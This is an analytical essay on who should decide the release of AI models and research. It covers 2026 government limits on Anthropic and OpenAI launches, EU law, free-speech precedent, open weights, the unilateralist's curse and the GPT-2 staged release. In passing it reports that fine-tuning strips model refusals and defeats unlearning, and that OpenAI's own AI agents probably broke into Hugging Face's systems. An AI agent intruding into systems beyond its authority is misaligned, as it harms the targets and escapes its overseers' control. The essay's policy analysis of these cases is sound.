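While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted the company to offer the model first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

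Altman told staff that officials would be approving access "customer by customer". Two days later, OpenAI wrote publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, in a statement quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Approving each customer goes beyond monitoring a list of names, because it lets officials choose which firms get the best tools before their competitors. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it keeps new tools from the people who defend computer systems.

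The preview counts as voluntary testing because OpenAI agreed to a request, but OpenAI's managers had just watched Anthropic lose its newest product overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in the executive order. Developers may therefore treat the scheme as compulsory even though it includes no veto.

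The White House said that it finished the testing framework on 1 August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it still had not published it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials had not disclosed what the framework contained, which companies took part or what law it relied on. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a campaign group that requested this information in August and sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for it on 1 September. The group supports rigorous testing of advanced models but objects to officials deciding by secret rules. Allen also describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. If so, it may leave out open-weight models, which most need checking before release.

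On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, unlike the audit laws that some states have passed. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That risk may deter companies, but it is hard for anyone else to predict.

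### What the European Union can do

The EU has no veto either, but its law sets out the consequences for a developer that ignores it. The Artificial Intelligence Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training ends.

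Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model by current methods, including deliberate attacks on it, as Libnanews explains. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents promptly, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the Commission a report on each such model by about the time they launch it, but they don't have to wait for an answer before launching.

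After release, the Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that breaks its duties, refuses access or ignores these demands up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

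If the Commission received a report like Amazon's about a model on sale in Europe, it could first open a formal dialogue with the developer, accept its promises and make them legally binding. The developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Commerce secured broadly similar promises from Anthropic, but it did so by private letter, after the models had gone offline.

The Act leaves large gaps in decisions about research. An order to withdraw a model would do as little about weights that people had already downloaded as Commerce's letter did. The Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, and its rules on models do not require anyone to submit a methods paper. The start-up's voice cloner would probably fall outside the systemic-risk duties, because it runs on a laptop and does one thing.

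### Secret reasons and political favour

Two of the main reasons for letting governments decide are that they have secret intelligence and that they answer to the public, but officials who act on secret intelligence can't fully explain their decisions to the public. Commerce's order may have been wise if it knew of a foreign group preparing an attack with Fable 5, but it was probably excessive if officials had only the Amazon report and Anthropic described that report fairly. Outsiders can't tell which was the case. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for all of them.

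Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Commerce restricted Anthropic by order in June, while the White House restricted OpenAI by request. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But a company in Anthropic's position can't check whether the dispute played a part, and other companies may conclude that good relations with the administration protect them better than good safeguards do.

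In the statement it published that night, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a statute could let a judge examine classified evidence in private, as US judges already do in some surveillance cases. The order to block a deployment, its legal basis and its expiry date could still be public.

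### Delay, and what would count as proof

The interventions of June 2026 were fairly short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI reportedly expected its preview to last a couple of weeks. The uncertainty may have done more harm than the delay, because on 12 June nobody at Anthropic knew whether the restrictions would last a week or a year. A fixed limit, like the 30 days in the executive order, would reduce that uncertainty. It would not answer OpenAI's objection that a delay leaves defenders with worse tools if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

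Approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs would take much longer. Clinical trials often last years, and developers replace their best models within months. It's also unclear what a trial of an AI model would measure. A drug trial compares patients who take a drug for a particular disease with patients who don't. A general model has thousands of uses, and people connect it to new tools after launch, so Libnanews suggests that an approval should specify the uses and conditions that evaluators examined.

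The worst harms are also rare, and they mostly fall on people who never use the model. Suppose 10,000 people try a model under supervision and none of them causes a disaster. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, an estimate found by dividing three by the number of trials. If 100 million people then used the model, as many as 30,000 could cause a disaster. The trial would also probably include few criminals.

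For rare catastrophes, then, an authority couldn't get the statistical evidence that Hinton wants. It would have to test what the model can do and judge how much that would help an attacker, as companies already do under their safety frameworks. It could still do this better than the companies, because it wouldn't have a product to launch and could use the same tests for all of them. Trials would work better for common harms, such as bad medical advice, which would show up among a few thousand users.

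### Free speech and restraint before publication

The US Constitution limits the government's power to block publication. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

Judges have been less firm in protecting the right to publish dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

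The closest parallel to the Fable 5 order is the 1990s dispute over encryption. The government required a licence to export strong encryption software and counted posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics when the dispute began, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him, holding that his source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or proper review by a court. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

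A US agency that tried to license AI methods papers would therefore probably lose. Model weights are harder to classify, because hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea, but researchers study them and companies run them as products. Access to a hosted model looks more like a service. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion Legaltech nevertheless argues in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency sanctions.

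*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how a US veto over releasing model weights might survive in court if judges treated weights as speech. The Supreme Court accepted that a state could review films before their release, but only if the censor either approved a film within a short fixed period or went to court and proved that it should be banned. The court also had to decide promptly. A testing agency could similarly hold back a model's weights for 30 days, after which it would have to persuade a judge to allow a longer delay. If it missed the deadline, the developer could publish. Under the voice-cloning board's rule, by contrast, weights stayed private if the board did not respond. The laboratory had accepted that rule in exchange for a grant, but the start-up has no such agreement with the government.

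## The case for publishing by default, with no one holding a veto

Under a rule like the film censor's, the start-up with the voice cloner would have to show an agency its weights and wait up to 30 days. Supporters of publishing by default would let it post the paper, code and weights as soon as they were finished, and no conference, board or agency could forbid a release in advance. Anyone could still choose not to publish, but supporters would treat publication as normal and expect reasons for holding back.

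### What supporters expect from openness

Other people can check a result properly only if they have whatever produced it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire the models they host, and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them. Filters on hosted models also rule out some studies, such as simulations of human behaviour that include toxic remarks. Open weights help safety research too. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement from Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, credits researchers' direct study of open weights with showing how easily an attacker can remove a model's refusals.

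Open release also lets more people benefit from a model. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer, and speakers of a language that big companies neglect can adapt the model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing at 2024 prices. A university group that can't afford to train such models can download them for free.

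Supporters say defenders need open models as well. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably done it. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the forensic work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. One incident doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. NVIDIA also has a financial interest in open models, because it sells the chips that most downloaded models run on.

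The broadest argument is that the developer of a closed model has the power to decide alone what the model will do for everyone, which matters more as people come to rely on such models for information. With open weights, people who disagree can change the model. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in an August 2026 essay that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* notes that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge for theirs.

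Some supporters worry more about governments. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the greater risk at present is the harm government restriction would do to innovation and liberty. The Fable 5 episode helps their case. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch the model off, every customer lost access, which could not have happened with a model running on their own computers.

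Publishing weights achieves only part of this. Researchers need the training data to trace a bias to its origin, and most open developers keep that data private. When Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of its training data (Willison 2026, *Inkling*). He gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, and few people own computers that could run a model that large. Open weights also do little to reduce a few companies' control over the chip supply.

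### Working out what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues wanted people to base their arguments about the danger of open models on evidence about marginal risk, and adapted a six-step test from computer security. They worked through the test for one threat, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. Their answers date from February 2024.

| Step | Answer for automated flaw-finding |
|---|---|
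| State the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search programs for flaws to exploit |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. They need one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first, put protections in layers, and pay people who report flaws |
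| What open models add | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this. The developer of a closed model could watch its users, but would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's |
| How easily defenders can respond | They can use AI too. Researchers had already improved a popular fuzzer with language models |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't upset the balance |

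They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that these six were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the danger, though not necessarily wrong.

Such an answer lasts only as long as the assumptions in the last row hold. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anyone considering an open release of a model that capable would have to run the test again rather than rely on the 2024 answer.

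The test doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models used to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and people had already been victims of this. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but once someone has tuned an open model to depict a particular person, people with no skill can use it.

Results also depend on the baseline, which rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model, as it does under DeepSeek's policy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. For example, if ten successive releases each made an attack 5% more likely than before, the attack would end up about 63% more likely. Tse and colleagues therefore want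 developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

### Controls where the harm happens

Even for the sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues didn't propose a veto on image models. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop their spread. The researchers thought it was feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of the images and of models tuned to make them. Legislators were considering penalties for making and sharing the images, though offenders can use anonymous or encrypted channels.

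In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to other threats. Propagandists find it harder to reach an audience than to write the text, so platforms are a better target for policy than the models. A phishing email does most of its damage through the malware that comes with it, which is equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote the email. Making a pathogen still requires a laboratory and the skill to use it, and governments can require companies that sell genetic sequences to screen their customers.

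For the voice cloner, this would mean prosecuting fraudsters for fraud, making caller numbers harder to fake, and getting banks to stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. These measures work no matter which model produced the voice, even one from a country with no release rules.

But publishing research can weaken downstream controls. If Microsoft's researchers had published their work on DNA screening before suppliers improved the software, they would have shown attackers how to get past a control that supporters of openness rely on.

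Civil liability is the other replacement for a veto, but supporters of publishing by default disagree with many advocates of liability about who should pay. Those advocates want developers to be liable because victims often can't find the person who harmed them or recover much money from that person, while a developer is easier to find and usually richer. Bommasani and colleagues oppose making developers liable for whatever people generate with their models or altered versions of them. An open developer can't monitor or block its users, so liability would burden it much more than a closed one. The same researchers object to licensing for a similar reason.

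European rules shift some responsibility to whoever alters a model. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. This rule suits businesses that build products on open models, but it doesn't address people who anonymously upload versions without safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harmful modifications.

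A narrower rule would make developers liable only for careless releases. A court could examine whether the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed and acted on the results. Kapoor and colleagues want open developers to state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to users, and a court could hold developers to that statement. An open developer could comply with such a rule because it concerns what the developer did while it still controlled the model.

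### Limits that supporters now accept

Critics of this position say that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even where nobody has shown that it is safe, a complaint made in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of release instead. Many prominent supporters had already begun to accept limits by 2024. In April that year the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil-society groups who held a wide range of views on open models. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, set out seven points on which they saw agreement emerging:

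1. Open and closed models both have a legitimate place, but a few models, mostly future ones, may need more restricted release.
2. Openness covers much more than weights, including data, documentation and the way people make the decision.
3. Publishing weights tends to magnify both the good and the harm a model can do.
4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risk and marginal benefit, with more testing for more capable models.
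5. There was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have.
6. Release decisions involve value judgements, so whoever makes them should be consistent and explain them publicly.
7. Open models are not the same thing as open-source software.

The Carnegie participants called the fifth point tentative because methods for assessing a model's overall effect were immature, and said that small models designed to do harm had received too little attention. For the risky minority of models, they recommended "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access before anyone publishes the weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2024) had used the phrase in March for small delays and tests in proportion to the risk, combined with a policy bias towards openness.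 The Carnegie participants left open who should decide and with what authority, so someone who opposes any veto could accept such friction if developers impose it on themselves.

The statements of 2026 also leave room for limits on release. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights, which does not rule out later ones. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). A week after the letter was published, Thinking Machines wrote that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

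Before publishing the weights of its Inkling model, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions did no better than existing open models on tasks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also admitted that it had not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, or what should stop a release.

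Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has gone further. With the safety organisation Concordia AI, it wrote a framework published in November 2026 (Tse et al.). Under the framework, developers publish the weights of models in a green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in a yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in a red zone. They should also set lower danger thresholds than for closed models, and judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training. Z.AI had already released GLM-5.3 in stages that August, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an API, and only then as weights.

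The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a trade with the leading US laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. A failed evaluation would work much like a veto.

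### A model that nobody can recall

The position is weakest when a release is both very dangerous and impossible to reverse. Suppose a company posts the weights of a model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as Mythos Preview. Within hours, people around the world have copied the weights, and the company can't get them back. The model's safeguards won't last either. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples let researchers defeat leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. If attackers use the model to shut down a hospital, the police can arrest them only after the attack, if they can find them.

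Without a veto, the least cautious company decides for everyone whether to release a potentially dangerous model, and the more companies have such a model, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges the danger.

Supporters reply that a developer can prepare before publishing. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so that they can patch their systems, then offering the public monitored access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence from each step supports it. Anthropic took the first of these steps when it gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview. Whether a delay gives defenders enough time depends partly on how soon others build models with the same ability.

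Another reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on data with hazardous material filtered out resisted later retraining for harm much better than models patched afterwards, and did as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Thinking Machines thinks filtering could work for knowledge that comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols. It would probably help less against cyberattacks, since a model that is good at general programming may not need special documents to find software flaws.

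Supporters also say that a veto can do lasting damage, because a company or agency that decides who may have the most capable models gains power that others may find hard to take back. Defenders who can't get a good model suffer harm too, though it is less visible than an attack.

These replies are persuasive for most research, because a mistaken release usually does limited damage and downstream controls can catch up. They are much less persuasive for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because if everyone waits for proof of marginal risk, it may come only when the catastrophe happens. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of and gives no way to weigh risks against benefits. Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supports it, which in effect reverses the burden of proof and means the most dangerous models are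 no longer published by default.

Anyone who accepts a red zone also has to say what happens when a developer ignores it. The threat of a lawsuit may restrain an established company with a lot to lose, but it would do little to stop a small group that wants to publish one model and then disband.

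## Whether holding back works when others can reach the same result

A small group that publishes one model and then disbands can also defeat the purpose of a company's decision to withhold a model, if the published one is as capable. Who makes a release decision matters only if the decision changes what attackers can do or how well defenders have prepared.

People disagree about how often holding back research works when others can reach the same result. Ovadya and Whittlestone set out the main positions in 2019. Some think criminals will eventually get any technology that is cheap to build or very rewarding, so restricting research is futile. Others think slowing its spread is worthwhile if defenders use the time. People also disagree about whether published research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication lets more people work on defences, but spam filters reportedly still work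 better when spammers don't know how they operate.

### One mistaken release is enough

Withholding a result gets harder as more groups become able to publish it, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N groups can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a result. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each group relies on its own estimate of the value, which has a random error. If each group has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

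Suppose ten groups have a result that should be withheld, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it by mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If three independent judges with the same error rate voted on it instead, at least two would have to be wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The vote does better because the middle estimate decides it, whereas the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome when anyone can publish. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most.

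Both figures assume that errors are independent, but groups that read the same papers and run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flawed test misleads every group, and that the groups' other errors are independent and bring each group's total risk to 10%. The chance that at least one of the ten wrongly releases falls to about 45%, and the chance of a wrong majority among three judges rises from 2.8% to about 5.8%. If all the errors were shared, both figures would be 10% and the panel would be no better than a single group. A board that relies on the developer's own tests therefore gets much less protection than it would if its errors were independent of the developer's.

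The groups could reduce the curse by sharing what they know, but for dangerous research that may be what they are trying to keep secret. A group can also correct for the curse by itself. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have held back, so it should ask whether it would still publish knowing that every other group had decided not to. In one version of the model, two groups should each publish only if their estimate of the benefit is at least about half a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) above zero. With four groups, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

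Few researchers will do this calculation. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggests a simpler norm, "comply in action, defy in thought". A group can keep believing it is right but leaves the decision to someone else. In a simulation with five decision-makers, letting the tallest person decide worked nearly as well as the full calculation. The more practical suggestion was to defer to existing laws and institutions. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons.

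Critics doubt that conformity is a good general rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support it. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three. Banks and telephone companies could respond to a voice cloner after its release, much as later trials do for the drug, but there is no such later stage for downloadable weights that could help cause a catastrophe.

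The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one of several reviewers can block a release, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. Suppose a useful paper needs approval from an employer, a conference, a review board and an agency, and each independently makes the mistake of refusing 10% of the time. The paper then has a 34% chance of being blocked, so adding vetoes is a poor way to prevent unilateral release. A single body that decides by majority prevents both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic member from deciding alone, provided that everyone able to publish accepts its rulings.

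### What a delay buys

Suppose a laboratory has found a weakness that defenders need six months to fix, and there is a 10% chance each month that another group will find it. The chance that no other group does in six months is 0.9^6, or 53%, so there is a 47% chance that one finds it before it is fixed. If the monthly chance is 2%, the 47% falls to 11%.

| Chance of rediscovery each month | Chance that it comes within six months | Average number of full months defenders get |
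|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 26% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 47% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 74% | 3.0 |

The relevant column depends on the defence. If the defence works only when complete, like a new standard that every bank must adopt before any of them can rely on it, the laboratory should look at the middle column. If it protects more people each month, the last column matters more, and a delay helps even when rediscovery is likely. The prospect of someone else finding the result is a weak argument for publishing unless they will find it very soon.

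Rediscovery causes harm only if the finder misuses or publishes the result. If half the groups that might find it would keep quiet, the monthly chance of a harmful rediscovery falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of losing the race falls from 47% to 26%. So a norm of keeping such results quiet can help even if only half the field follows it.

However, the monthly chance rises as computing gets cheaper, and it may jump when a laboratory announces that it is withholding a result, because competitors then know the result is possible. It is probably also high when several companies have similar models. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

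### How long GPT-2 stayed scarce

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented test of delaying an AI release. Shevlane interviewed several of the people who built similar models while OpenAI was holding back the largest version.

| Date in 2019 | Who built it | Model | What they made available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Grover, which writes fake news articles | Training code and smaller models; researchers could request the largest by email |
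| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | A copy of the full GPT-2, though a weaker one | He decided not to publish the model |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, slightly worse than the full GPT-2 | The full model |
| September | The software company Salesforce | CTRL, slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer | The full model |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-2 | The full model |

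Shevlane estimated that the staged release of GPT-2 delayed malicious people from downloading something similar to the full model by about four to seven months, and called it a partial success. The estimate measures how long access was limited, not how much misuse the delay prevented.

Replication didn't require a large laboratory. Leahy spent about 200 hours on the project and had never used the main software tools before. Google's cloud service gave him free computing that he valued at around $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 of free computing from the same programme, but one of them thought a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. That student told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work done on its own chips. Google's competitor NVIDIA released code for training even larger models on its chips, but kept the weights of its own model private.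 The length of OpenAI's delay therefore depended partly on competition between chip suppliers, which had no role in the release decision.

The secrecy attracted Leahy, who said it was "much cooler to do something scary". A call with OpenAI changed some of his beliefs about misuse, but he still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher thought that GPT-2 would do little harm but that a habit of caution would matter for later systems.

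Companies mostly followed OpenAI's lead. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each kept some models private because of the risks. Facebook, for example, withheld its poker-playing system, which people could have used to cheat online. Shevlane attributes this partly to internal review, since a company can stop its researchers from publishing, while a university has little power to do so. But Salesforce released CTRL, and its researchers argued that voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to control misuse.

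### Four problems with restricting research

The GPT-2 episode also illustrates some of the four problems that Ovadya and Whittlestone saw with restricting access to research. One of the four is the composition problem, in which results that look harmless separately become dangerous together. Withholding one paper then achieves nothing if another provides what it left out. This is especially hard to prevent in AI, because developers can often adapt a model trained for one purpose to another.

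The slow drip problem is that a field can reach a dangerous ability in steps too small for anyone to say which one to withhold. GPT-2 was only slightly better than the previous best model at predicting text from Wikipedia, and one researcher mocked the idea that this small margin made it dangerous. Shevlane attributes the small steps partly to how researchers get credit. Most of it goes to a paper's first and last authors, so researchers have little reason to join large, long projects. A laboratory that says its own step is the dangerous one also appears to be claiming a breakthrough. OpenAI focused on the danger of generated text, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead, although people could also use language models for surveillance.

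The conflation problem arises when the capability researchers want to build is also the one people could misuse. A program that holds a convincing conversation can comfort people or manipulate them. Researchers can't remove the dangerous part from a paper about such a program, because it is also the useful part. Controlling who uses the program makes more sense than redacting its description.

The defector problem is that a group that ignores an agreement to hold back research can gain an advantage over those that keep it. The pressure to defect was mild in 2019, when the reward was mostly academic credit. It is much stronger now that companies earn billions of dollars from their models.

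The composition and slow drip problems are worst for methods papers and less serious for trained models, which developers can test before release. The defector problem affects trained models at least as much as methods papers, because any company can choose to publish its weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

When a developer keeps a leading model's weights private, the public lacks access to a model it can download with the same capabilities only until someone else releases one. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many tests of ability, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the gap at three months.

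For misuse, open models' lag behind closed models in particular skills matters more than their average lag. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured cyber skills and found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

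The range comes from two kinds of test, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in websites, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed Claude model from February. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the lag was about seven months. AISI considered this weaker evidence because the test had fewer scenarios. The simulation also had no active defenders, so it doesn't show how well the models would do in a real attack.

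Later estimates don't show a steadily shrinking gap. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. In a joint British and American government test, another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at writing attacks on a web browser's code, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found that open models were usually two to six months behind on a general index when they came out. The shortest lag listed in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

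General indexes may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't tune their models for, and suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a measured gap of four months nearly eight.

The strongest open models are also hard to run. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires at least eight top-end chips. A gang with one ordinary server therefore has to wait longer than a state for the same capabilities, unless it rents the model from a hosting service.

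Attackers may not need the best model. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk argues that when a model becomes good enough for practical work matters more than whether it is the best. RedMonk thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open ones between April and July 2026, five to eight months later. Once open models are good enough, attackers have a usable tool however far ahead the closed models get.

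Most of these estimates are for closed models that companies sell access to. Competitors can train on the answers these models give, which they couldn't do if the developer kept the model entirely to itself. Complete secrecy might therefore delay competitors longer than keeping only the weights private.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A few months' delay is worth having only if publication would help attackers more than defenders. To judge how much it would help attackers, Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it if it were published. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A gang with one good programmer could gain a lot from a paper on voice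 cloning, while a gang that can't program, or an intelligence service with its own speech researchers, would gain little.

Publishing a new idea helps skilled groups that would not have thought of it, releasing code helps less skilled groups, and releasing weights helps anyone who can't afford to train the model.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it would spread. These factors favor publishing software flaws, since a company can often fix one in weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. With nuclear weapons, a centrifuge blueprint doesn't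 help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it would help defenders even less.

AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than software. Detecting AI output helps only to a point. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles that their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on them. A detector for cloned voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes mistake real people for clones. Defenders are also often large technology companies, which may well have made the discovery themselves, so they learn less from publication.

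Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publication, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

Their 2020 argument fits the cyber abilities of 2026 less well, because a software flaw found by a model can usually be patched. Publishing a flaw after its patch is ready favours defenders, but publishing the model's weights lets anyone keep finding new flaws, each of which needs its own patch. Defenders can run the model too, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2 when its systems were broken into, but an attacker still needs only one unpatched flaw.

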